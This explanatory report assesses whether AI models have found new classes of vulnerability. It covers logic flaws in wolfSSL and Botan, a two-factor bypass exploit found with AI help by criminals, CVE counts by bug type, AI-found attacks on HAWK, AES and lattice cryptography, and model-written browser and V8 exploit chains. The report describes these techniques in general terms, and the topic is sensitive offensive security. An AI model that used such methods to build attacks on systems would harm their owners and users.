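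An attacker can choose both of those details, so a match doesn't show that two certificates are the same. The flaw appeared in version 3.11.0, when Botan's developers added code that relied on the function to recognise the exact certificate. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) says that an attacker's certificate could then pass as trusted, and classifies the flaw as improper certificate validation, a familiar type. The public record appeared on 7 April 2026, the same day Carlini and colleagues mentioned a newly public certificate bypass among Mythos Preview's finds, so they presumably meant this one.

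Unlike the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs, the Botan flaw had not gone unnoticed for decades, but it shows how a model's ability to read code can help. The function ran as written, so the mistake becomes visible only when someone compares what the function does with what its name implies and what the new code needed it to do.

It is harder to claim that earlier automated tools could not find flaws of this kind. Since at least 2014, researchers have tested certificate checks by generating unusual certificates and comparing how several libraries respond. If one library accepts a certificate that the others reject, at least one of them is probably wrong, so testers can detect a likely flaw even when nothing crashes. Signature checks are also fairly easy to test, because a library should reject any signature made without the secret key. These methods might still have missed the wolfSSL and Botan flaws.

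Carlini and colleagues mention other logic flaws without giving their causes. Some web applications let attackers make themselves administrators or log in without a password or two-factor code. In the Linux kernel, one flaw came from code that deliberately revealed a memory address, which helped attackers get around a defence that depends on keeping such addresses secret. The effects are familiar, but the web application flaws can't be classified properly without more detail.

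### The criminals' login bypass

Criminals also seem to have used AI to find a logic flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an exploit that a group of criminals planned to use in a large-scale attack. It bypassed *two-factor authentication* (a second proof of identity besides a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Google worked with the tool's makers to disclose the flaw, and says it may have prevented the attack.

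The attacker still needed a valid user name and password. The flaw let them skip the second login step because a developer had written a "trust assumption" into the code, an exception that made the program trust the user without further proof. Google doesn't say what circumstance triggered the exception or how long it had been there.

A made-up example shows why this is difficult for ordinary tools. Suppose the shop requires staff to enter a password and a code from their phone, but a developer added an exception for requests labelled as coming from the office. If the program accepts the label without checking it, anyone who knows a staff password can add the label and log in from anywhere without the code.

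A fuzzer would miss this for the same reason it misses the invoice flaw. Even if a request happened to include the right label and a valid password, the program would just return the normal staff page. A typical static analyser would also miss it, because the program only compares a label and allows the login, without any dangerous operation such as a database command.

As with the invoice flaw, a model can infer the missing rule from the rest of the program. It might read a comment saying that all staff accounts need a code, then detect that the office exception contradicts it. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this "effectively reading the developer's intent", but says models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations, where an apparent contradiction may be deliberate.

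This sort of bypass is easier to confirm than the invoice flaw, because a program that offers two-factor authentication is clearly supposed to require the second factor. A successful login without it is strong evidence of a flaw.

The AI's role is less certain. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The exploit contained long explanatory comments, an invented severity score and the tidy formatting typical of code from a language model. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have noticed the exception and then asked a model to write the code. The amount of human help is also unknown.

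Other attackers in the same report experimented with an add-on for Claude based on more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that WooYun, a Chinese platform, had collected between 2010 and 2016. They wanted to help the model notice logic flaws it might otherwise miss. If this works, it should make familiar logic flaws easier to find, but it doesn't directly help the model recognise unfamiliar ones.

### Where the finds belong on the scale

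The memory and arithmetic errors are all new instances regardless of their age, although the first PHP flaw is a less certain case because developers already suspected it. Models given less direction did not find stranger bugs. Heelan told o3 which class to look for, while Mythos Preview was asked only to find a vulnerability, and both found memory errors with well-known remedies.

Carlini and colleagues chose the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and virtual machine bugs because they were particularly interesting, yet even these had familiar causes. But when the team published its account, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and most of the details were secret. Some of those vulnerabilities could have had unfamiliar causes.

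Logic flaws as a group are only partly new to automation. Google and Carlini and colleagues both say that earlier tools were poor at finding them, which is plausible because those tools usually lacked a suitable oracle. But automated tests already existed for the areas where the wolfSSL and Botan flaws occurred. The login bypass has the best claim to being new to automation, since finding it seems to require understanding what the developer meant to enforce. Its place on the second step is still provisional, because nobody has reported running older tools on that program and seeing them fail, and the evidence that AI found the flaw is indirect.

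| Find | AI and human help | Main cause | Age when found | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux file sharing | o3; a researcher chose the code and the bug class | Use-after-free | Not stated | New instance |
| OpenBSD | Mythos Preview; no help after the prompt | Missing range check and integer overflow | 27 years | New instance |
| FFmpeg | Mythos Preview; no help after the prompt | Slice number equal to a special marker, causing an out-of-bounds write | 16 years | New instance |
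| FreeBSD file server | Mythos Preview; no help after the prompt | Buffer overflow | 17 years | New instance |
| Virtual machine monitor | Mythos Preview; little or no help | Out-of-bounds write in unsafe code | Not stated | New instance, in a memory-safe program |
| Java decoder | OpenAI's Codex; guided by a researcher | Negative length, causing an out-of-bounds write | Probably about 5 years | New instance, in a memory-safe language |
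| PHP memory limit | AI tools; guided by researchers who knew of earlier flaws | Use of unfinished data | At least 17 years | New instance at most; developers already suspected it |
| PHP leftover data | AI tools; guided by researchers | Use-after-free | Not stated | New instance |
| wolfSSL | Mythos Preview; probably little help | Missing range check on signatures | Not stated | New instance |
| Botan | Probably Mythos Preview; probably little help | Improper certificate validation | Recent | New instance |
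| Criminals' login bypass | Unknown model; human help unknown | Trust exception written into the code | Not stated | Provisionally new to automation |

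## What do counts by bug type show?

Finders choose which bugs to describe in detail, so the well-known AI finds may not be typical. Large counts by bug type should give a fairer picture, but the counts published in 2026 disagree. Memory corruption makes up about half of what AI systems found in one count, while memory and calculation errors make up only 4% in another. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of programs to search. None of the counts could have revealed a new class of bug, because each sorts bugs into existing types.

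### Most AI finds are missing from the public records

Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that CVE records have no standard tag for bugs that AI found. Counting them means looking for an AI system's name in the credits, or in lists that AI companies publish. Lbath and colleagues did this for the whole CVE list and found 268 such records from 2025 and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026, or about 2.6% of all records from those ten months. The true share is almost certainly higher, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder and most records don't name a tool.

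Many finds never get a CVE record. Cloud companies, for example, often fix flaws in their own services without requesting one. Other finds have no record yet because they are waiting for a patch. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that only 126 of them had led to published CVE records as of July 2026.

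The finds that do appear come from a few organisations, and a count can easily miss one of these organisations. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that AISLE, a company with an AI code analyser, had listed 287 CVEs credited to it by July 2026. That month, the security company Securin published a study with only about 185 AI-found bugs in total, so it must have left out at least a hundred of AISLE's, though some of those may date from before 2026.

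### Half the findings, or 4%

The higher figure comes from Securin's study, *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), which compared the AI-credited bugs with all 40,323 CVEs that Securin counted for 2026. Memory corruption accounted for 50.1% of the CWE labels on the AI-credited bugs, against 18.4% of the labels overall. Injection flaws, such as SQL injection, accounted for 4.2% of the labels on the AI-credited bugs, against 23.0% overall.

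Later, the same article gives the memory-corruption shares as 57.7% and 19.0% without explaining the change, and the number of AI-credited bugs as both 186 and 185. But memory corruption is about three times as common in the AI-credited set on either pair of figures, so the different shares don't change the main result. The percentages are shares of labels rather than of bugs, so a bug with three labels counts three times.

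The lower figure comes from NOVA, Unit 42's multi-agent system. In two months it searched 3,915 open-source projects and produced 14,090 findings that passed its checks. Memory and calculation errors made up 557 of these, or 4.0%. The total rises to 1,121, or 8.0%, with errors in which a program mismanages resources or lets an attacker overload it. The other 92% included missing permission checks, path traversal, code injection and *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something for them.

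The two sources draw almost opposite conclusions. Verma writes that AI finds are concentrated in deep, code-level weaknesses such as memory corruption. Unit 42 emphasises how far AI has moved beyond the crash-causing bugs that fuzzers already found. Each conclusion suits the company behind it, as both sell security products. Securin, which published Verma's article, helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, and the article warns that past patterns are becoming a poor guide to that decision. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a service that blocks attacks on flaws before a patch exists, and the NOVA article promotes it.

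Unit 42's and Securin's counts can both be right because they cover almost entirely different bugs. When Unit 42 checked its 14,090 findings against public sources, only 85 matched a known vulnerability, so the rest could not have been in Securin's data.

### How the choice of programs changes the result

Memory corruption is common in C and C++, but only 39 of the 3,915 projects NOVA searched were in those languages, while 3,833 were in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. The C and C++ projects had many more findings per project, but their 1,925 findings were still only 13.7% of the total. Most of the other findings were in memory-safe languages.

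Unit 42 says that memory-safety and resource-management flaws dominate its C and C++ findings. The highest share they could have there is easy to work out. If all 1,121 memory and resource errors were in C and C++ programs, they would make up

1,121 ÷ 1,925 = 58%

of the findings in those languages. The real share must be somewhat lower, since programs in any language can run out of time or memory, as many of the Java programs in DARPA's contest did.

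If NOVA had searched different programs but found the same mix of bugs within each language, memory and resource errors' share of all findings would have been 58% multiplied by the share of findings from C and C++. This assumes that these errors occur only in those two languages.

| Share of findings from C and C++ | Memory and resource errors as a share of all findings |
|---|---|
| 13.7% (NOVA's actual search) | 8% |
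| 50% | 29% |
| 86% | 50% |
| 100% | 58% |

The same system could therefore have produced a figure like Unit 42's or one like Securin's. Securin doesn't say how much of its AI-credited set is C and C++, but the examples it names suggest a large share. Of the five, three are Windows networking components and one is the web server nginx, all four written mainly in C or C++.

The two companies' categories may not match, which weakens this calculation. If only the 557 memory and calculation errors are comparable to what Securin calls memory corruption, they make up at most 29% of the C and C++ findings. That is still seven times the 4.0% that Unit 42 reports overall, so the choice of programs matters a great deal, but it would not explain Securin's 50.1% on its own. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the companies classify bugs. MITRE's catalogue treats a buffer overflow as a failure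 to control a resource, so one company could record a bug as a resource error that the other would record as a memory error.

The counts may also partly reflect the instructions and models used. NOVA's instructions direct its agents towards flaws such as path traversal and injection. Different models find different bugs. When Unit 42 ran several models on the same 14 projects, the most productive one found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. *HoF-Bench* tested ten models on 95 bugs that AISLE had already found. Given some background information, all ten found the same 21 bugs and missed the same 11.

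NOVA's total may also count some mistakes more than once. Unit 42 reports 1,280 flaws in shared packages, and another 4,141 cases in which an application could reach such a flaw through its own code. It doesn't say whether the 14,090 findings include those cases. If they do, those cases make up almost 30% of the total, and the types of flaw common in popular packages are overrepresented.

### A changed mix and a new type

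Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) makes the most direct claim that AI is measurably changing the types of vulnerabilities people find. Its main evidence is that 50% of the flaws Google considered likely AI discoveries allow *remote code execution*, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution means that an attacker can run their own code on the machine over a network. Google also rated fewer of the AI-found flaws low-risk, 39% compared with 69% of the others, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

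This claim is about the mix of bug types. If more bug-hunters switched from testing websites to reading the code of network servers, they would report more overflows and fewer flaws like the one on the shop's invoice page. The mix would change a lot, but every bug could still have a well-known cause and remedy.

Remote code execution is also an effect that many kinds of bug can have, so a higher share of it could come from any mix of them, including very old kinds. Google's main example is a flaw that an AI agent from the company Hacktron found by itself in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw is a command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a system command. This kind of bug is even older than SQL injection.

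Google's researchers say the difference "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems", because people point AI agents at important infrastructure and at the boundaries between users with different privileges. A result from Lbath and colleagues supports this explanation. They compared AI-credited CVE records with other records from the same issuers, such as Microsoft or the Linux kernel project, which each cover particular software. About the same share of each group was rated critical or high. The two studies measure severity differently, since Google uses its own ratings, but AI finds seem less exceptional when compared with other bugs in similar software.

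The broadest count also comes from Lbath and colleagues, in a study led by researchers at NIST, the US standards agency. None of the three institutions involved sells security products. The number of CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and rose in every class of vulnerability. AI systems that found more bugs of every kind would produce this pattern, but so would several causes that have little to do with AI. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites two of them from FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. Security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub rose 449%, and activity rose 3,119% at VulnCheck, a company that has been assigning CVE numbers to a backlog of older flaws.

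The rise across all classes is therefore weak evidence about which classes of bug AI tends to find. It also can't show whether any of the 89,749 bugs were of a new class, since the study sorted every record into one of its existing groups.

### Models and a static analyser on the same code

A fair comparison would give different methods the same code to search. Snyk, which sells a static analyser called Snyk Code, ran a small test of this kind. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) gave ten small JavaScript applications to Claude models in five configurations, such as Opus 4.6 at medium effort. Each configuration examined each application five times, for a total of 250 runs. The researchers then compared the models' reports with 44 findings from Snyk Code.

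| Type of flaw | Share of Snyk Code's findings that the models matched |
|---|---|
| Injection of code, system commands or SQL | 100% in every configuration |
| Server-side request forgery | 100% in every configuration |
| Path traversal | 50% to 53% |
| Missing limits on resource use | 8% to 48% |
| Improper cleaning of input | 0% to 20% |

The models did best on flaws with a distinctive, familiar pattern. They did worse where the same mistake occurred in several places, because they tended to report only one or two examples. In the largest application, several functions handled file attachments unsafely, and the best-scoring model there missed every path traversal on Snyk Code's list in all five runs.

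Harmless code that resembled a familiar bug also led to false reports. In one application, a function appeared to send a visitor's text to a database, but it only printed the text and returned an empty list. All 25 runs on that application reported SQL injection. In another application, however, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real.

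Snyk Code scored 100% throughout only because its own output was the answer key. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and describe the test as a measure of agreement, so it doesn't show which method finds more real bugs. The models are also older than the best available by the end of 2026, and the applications are tiny.

Under this design, a model that noticed an unfamiliar kind of bug would also have got no credit, because its report would have matched nothing in Snyk Code's list. The report would have joined 161 distinct unmatched findings, half of which appeared in only one run out of five. Some of the 161 were false alarms, and a busy reviewer might well ignore them all.

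### Whether attackers use AI-found bugs more often

If attackers exploited AI-found bugs at an unusual rate, that might suggest the bugs were different in some way. Analyses from two companies seem to contradict each other on this. Verma found that attackers had exploited 4 of the 185 AI-credited bugs (2.16%), compared with 0.52% of all 2026 CVEs, and concludes that AI-found bugs deserve extra urgency. Garrity, of VulnCheck, combined his own tracking of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. He found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-credited flaws (1.3%), compared with 1.4% overall, and concludes that AI-found bugs are no more likely than others to be exploited.

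Most of the disagreement comes from the baselines, because the sources use different numbers to calculate an overall exploitation rate.

| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Divided by | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to August | 0.23% |
| Verma | CVEs from 2026 | CVEs from 2026 | 0.52% |
| Garrity | CVEs of any age, if the first evidence of exploitation came in the first half of 2026 | CVEs published in the first half of 2026 | 1.4% |

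Garrity's baseline, unlike his figure for AI-found flaws, includes old flaws that attackers had only just started to use, so it is higher than the rate for new flaws. A fairer baseline, estimated from his numbers, is about 0.6%, which is close to Verma's 0.52%. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws, and if that is 1.4% of the CVEs published in the half-year, about 35,000 were published. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of these within 31 days of publication.

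Against that baseline, Garrity's 1.3% would mean that attackers exploited AI-found flaws about twice as often as other new flaws. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 14 exploited flaws did not all have to meet the 31-day limit. Still, it suggests that the two datasets show a difference in the same direction, despite their conflicting headlines.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Only four of the 185 bugs were exploited, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.5%. Verma also writes that AI-found bugs are five times as likely to have a public exploit, but the article's figures, 29 of 185 (about 15.7%) against 4.10%, give a ratio of just under four.

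The timing could hide part of the effect. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Project Glasswing began only in April and similar efforts from Microsoft and OpenAI began in May, so attackers had little time to use many of these flaws before Garrity's count ended in June. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest here, because it sells information about which flaws attackers are exploiting.

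Even a real difference would probably have more to do with the software than with the bugs. AI companies look for flaws in widely used programs, which attackers also prefer. The BeyondTrust flaw was an ordinary command injection, and attackers began exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* measures exploitation across all the flaws in a company's software, not only those credited to AI, so missing AI credits don't affect its results. It compares large US companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese companies. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited stayed about the same. This suggests that attackers had not been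 using most of the extra flaws. The comparison does not show whether the flaws had unusual causes.

### Why CWE labels cannot reveal a new class

None of the counts by type can show that a bug has a new cause, because such a bug gets an existing label and is added to the total for an old type, as happened with Spectre.

Two studies show how this can lead to opposite conclusions. Both cover bugs in programs that use language models, regardless of who or what found them. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined GitHub security advisories for such programs and found 99 different CWE labels, of which code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences. It concluded that there was "continuity rather than divergence", since no weakness specific to language models had emerged.

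*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) looked at a narrower group of vulnerabilities, in which an LLM is part of the chain of events that causes the harm. Four injection and execution labels accounted for 65.9% of the weaknesses, but the paper argued that these labels fail to capture the model's role and that the vulnerabilities are "not merely conventional injection bugs".

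Suppose the shop adds a chatbot that turns customers' questions into database commands. A customer words a question so that the model writes a command to list everyone's orders, and the program runs it. The flaw would probably be labeled SQL injection. The usual remedy, quoting the customer's text safely, wouldn't help, because the model writes the whole command itself. A different precaution would help, such as giving the chatbot's database account very limited permissions. It's debatable whether needing a different remedy makes the flaw a new class, since limiting permissions is also an old idea. A count of CWE labels would record it as SQL injection whether or not the class is new.

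### What a usable measure would look like

The simplest alternative is to watch for additions to the CWE catalogue. If MITRE created an entry because of a bug found by an AI system, that would be strong evidence that the cause was unfamiliar, because specialists have to review the entry. But the entry for Spectre's cause took six years to appear, and most AI finds date from 2025 or 2026, so the absence of such entries would mean very little yet. MITRE also adds entries to split familiar causes into narrower categories, so each addition would still have to be checked against the remedy test.

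Bugs that fit none of the usual categories, such as those in the large "other" group in the FuzzingBrain team's breakdown, would give an earlier signal. Most bugs in such a group will be known types too rare to list separately, or bugs that nobody had time to classify. Still, a bug with a new cause is more likely to be there than among the buffer overflows. A troublesome fix, like the one for PHP's memory-limit flaw, is another good reason to look closely at a bug's cause, even if it turns out to be familiar.

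Reviewers would then have to read the faulty code and the fix for each bug, and apply both halves of the test for a new class. They should not know which bugs AI found, and the set should include human-found bugs from the same programs, because an unusual result might otherwise reflect unusual software. At least two people should judge each bug, because even members of the CWE team disagree about ambiguous cases.

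A random sample alone would not be enough, because new classes are so rare. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen AI finds and saw nothing new, the true rate could be as high as about 1% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases examined). In a collection the size of NOVA's, 1% would be about 140 bugs. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or 14 bugs, would take roughly 3,000 reviews. Reviewers would do better to start with bugs that had vague labels or difficult fixes, and use a random sample only to estimate how many unusual bugs that selection misses.

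The main practical obstacle to an independent review is access. Unit 42 and Anthropic hold the details of thousands of findings that they can't safely publish until maintainers have fixed the bugs. Reviewers would have to wait for those fixes, or the companies would have to show them the unpatched bugs in confidence.

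## Has any AI system discovered a new class or technique of attack?

AI systems have discovered new techniques, but none of their published finds is clearly a new class of attack. Counts by bug type can't show whether a class or technique is new, so the evidence must come from individual cases. The best candidates are the faster attacks that Claude models have found on the mathematics underlying cryptography. An exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine is also a good candidate. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but they have published too little for outsiders to classify the weaknesses.

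### Attacks on HAWK and AES

The wolfSSL and Botan flaws were programming mistakes, which developers can correct without changing the algorithm. A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even one with no coding mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks by Mythos Preview on two algorithms, HAWK and a shortened version of AES.

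HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme. NIST is considering it in its search for signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. To recover the secret key, an attacker has to work out how two descriptions of the same grid relate to each other.

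Symmetry can make this easier. (A square grid, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn.) Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a suitable symmetry would make an attack possible, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

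This attack is a new technique on the four-step scale, because nobody had described it before and it achieves something that earlier attacks could not. It isn't a new class, because researchers had already identified this type of symmetry as a danger, and the usual remedy for an algorithm that turns out weaker than expected, using longer keys, still works.

Humans contributed little, at least to the central idea. One Anthropic researcher worked with the model for a week, mostly giving advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography. Two copies of the model found the central idea together. The first rejected it as infeasible, the second worked out how to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

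Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The full version it studied scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

That attack belongs to a family called *meet-in-the-middle*, which saves time by storing intermediate results in a huge table and looking them up later. At one stage, the previous best attack had to look up each of 256 possible values. Mythos Preview's idea, which it named the "Möbius Bridge", was to use a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with some further savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

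The Möbius Bridge is also a new technique, though a more modest one. It extends a long line of published attacks, much as return-oriented programming extended earlier ways of reusing code. But return-oriented programming defeated a defence that people relied on, while the AES attack is still completely impractical. It assumes that the attacker can choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages and get the defender to encrypt them, and it doesn't work against AES with the full ten rounds.

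The researcher who ran the AES project contributed persistence more than ideas. The model at first declined to try, saying "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. After the researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible, it rewrote its own harness to search for novel ideas. Over the next three days it received only three substantive messages, with instructions to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for hard findings. The model came up with the new idea itself, but the researcher also did part of the research by choosing a worthwhile problem and refusing easy answers.

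Two researchers also had to spend nearly a month checking the mathematics of the AES attack, which the model had developed in a week. They couldn't test the attack by running it, because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages. By contrast, anyone can verify a HAWK attack by running it on a key and seeing whether it recovers the secret.

Mythos Preview has since found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ steps, while this one runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. That is a bigger practical improvement than either of the others, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe the method, so it is impossible to tell whether the model had a new idea or applied known ones better.

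### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

An internal Claude model found a more important result, which Anthropic published in November 2026. It concerns *learning with errors*, a problem that many of the new quantum-resistant systems rely on. The task is to recover secret numbers from a long list of equations, each slightly wrong. Ordinary algebra would quickly solve exact equations, but the small errors make the problem very hard. It is closely related to finding particular points in a lattice.

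The equations take up a lot of space, so designers often use *structured* lattices, in which a fixed algebraic rule generates a whole block of equations from a short list of numbers. This makes keys much smaller, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks had made essentially no use of this pattern. Claude's algorithm does use it, and runs in *quasi-polynomial time* on a quantum computer.

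That term describes how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Here, *n* is the size of each structured block. The table uses three simple formulas to illustrate different types of growth, not the actual amount of work any attack takes.

| Type of growth | Formula | *n* = 256 | *n* = 512 | *n* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | *n*³ | 2²⁴ | 2²⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Quasi-polynomial | *n* to the power log₂ *n* | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁸¹ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
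| Exponential | 2 to the power *n* | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

When growth is exponential, a designer can offset any increase in computing power by making the blocks somewhat larger, but larger blocks help much less when growth is quasi-polynomial.

However, the algorithm is not usable in practice. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two NIST standards concerned, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. Older attacks would need vastly less computation, though they are also far beyond practical reach.

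The new attack takes an enormous amount of computation partly because NIST's standards increase security by adding more blocks, while keeping the block size *n* at 256. The number of blocks is called the *rank*. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a blog post by the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who says the computation needed grows exponentially with a power of the rank. Aaronson thinks the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this scaling.

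CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the systems they replace. Anthropic also reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that those lattices are secure.

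Specialists treated the algorithm as new. Ryan calls it "a new line of attack" that researchers will have to explore. Just before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the method must be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally. He hadn't seen it and was inferring this from the result, but the inference was reasonable because nobody had expected a quantum computer to solve these problems so efficiently.

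The general danger was less of a surprise, because people had suspected the cause of the weakness for years without knowing how to exploit it. When NIST chose its standards in 2022, Aaronson asked people why they didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, which would make a clever algorithm for breaking them less likely. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

CIRG mentions another recent attack on structured lattices, which needs no quantum computer but runs in only slightly less than exponential time. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. CIRG does not identify who or what devised the attack.

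### Where mathematical attacks belong on the scale

The scale was meant for mistakes in software, so it fits these attacks awkwardly. HAWK's weakness came from relying on a problem that was easier than its designers thought, rather than from faulty code.

The same words could describe the cause of every such failure, and then no attack on an algorithm could ever count as a new class. If attacks are instead classified by the particular mathematical property they exploit, such as HAWK's symmetry, almost every good attack would be a new class. The answer depends on the level of description, as it does for software bugs, and the remedy test helps here too.

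Cryptographers can defend against the lattice algorithm by adding more blocks, which steeply increases the computation the attack needs, or by using unstructured lattices, which the attack doesn't affect. Both defenses existed before the attack, so the algorithm is a new technique rather than a new class of attack. It is the best evidence so far that an AI system can produce a new technique that specialists consider important. By contrast, the discovery in the 1990s that secret keys leak through the time a calculation takes required a new defense. Longer keys didn't stop the leak, so programmers had to learn to write code whose timing didn't depend on the secret.

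Although it counts as a technique, a practical attack on a widely used cryptographic algorithm could be as disruptive for defenders as a new class of bug. Unlike return-oriented programming, which needs an ordinary vulnerability to start from, it would work against flawless software. Programmers couldn't fix it with a few lines of code. Everyone would have to switch to another algorithm, and encrypted messages that an attacker had already recorded would stay exposed.

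### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They add that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice papers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the NIST standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

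The statement doesn't name the algorithms or explain the methods, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. It doesn't say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, or whether the two companies found the same weakness. It says that researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, but not how much of the work the models did. A model could have done anything from working alone for a week to assisting an expert.

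According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US agencies said on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true if the attacks are expensive today but likely to get cheaper.

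These findings may turn out to be the most important on the list, but nobody outside a small group can judge how new they are. The advice to defenders weakly suggests a new technique against algorithms that people already planned to replace, rather than a new class of attack. A new class would need a new remedy, but the companies and the US government recommend standards that NIST had already prepared for the threat from quantum computers. The method could also work in some unfamiliar way to which the new standards happen to be immune.

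### Exploits and chains of flaws

An exploit can be new even when the flaws it uses are familiar, because an attacker can combine them in an unfamiliar way. Attackers often need more than one flaw because modern software has several layers of protection. In a browser, for example, an attacker may use one flaw to take over the process that displays a web page and others to escape the sandboxes around it. Security specialists call such a combination a *chain*.

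Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues present this exploit as one of the model's more impressive results. The exploit used a *heap spray*, which fills memory with the attacker's data so that a stray access is likely to land on some of it. Human attackers have used heap sprays and chains of browser flaws for many years. The model's exploit for the FreeBSD file server relied on return-oriented programming, Shacham's method of chaining together snippets of code already in the target's memory. The model split the chain across several network packets, which was a clever adaptation of an existing technique.

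The exploits are better evidence of skill than of invention, because a specialist would have recognised the methods. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning, work that had previously needed a specialist.

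A better candidate for a new technique comes from ExploitBench, a test built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gives a model a bug in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixed it, and asks for an exploit. Programs score the result, not people or models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 bugs. Only one other model did so, for two bugs, and it used a proprietary harness.

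For one of the 41 bugs, CVE-2023-6702, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, which matters because attackers may get only one try. Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the bug, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" with no public information about the technique to draw on.

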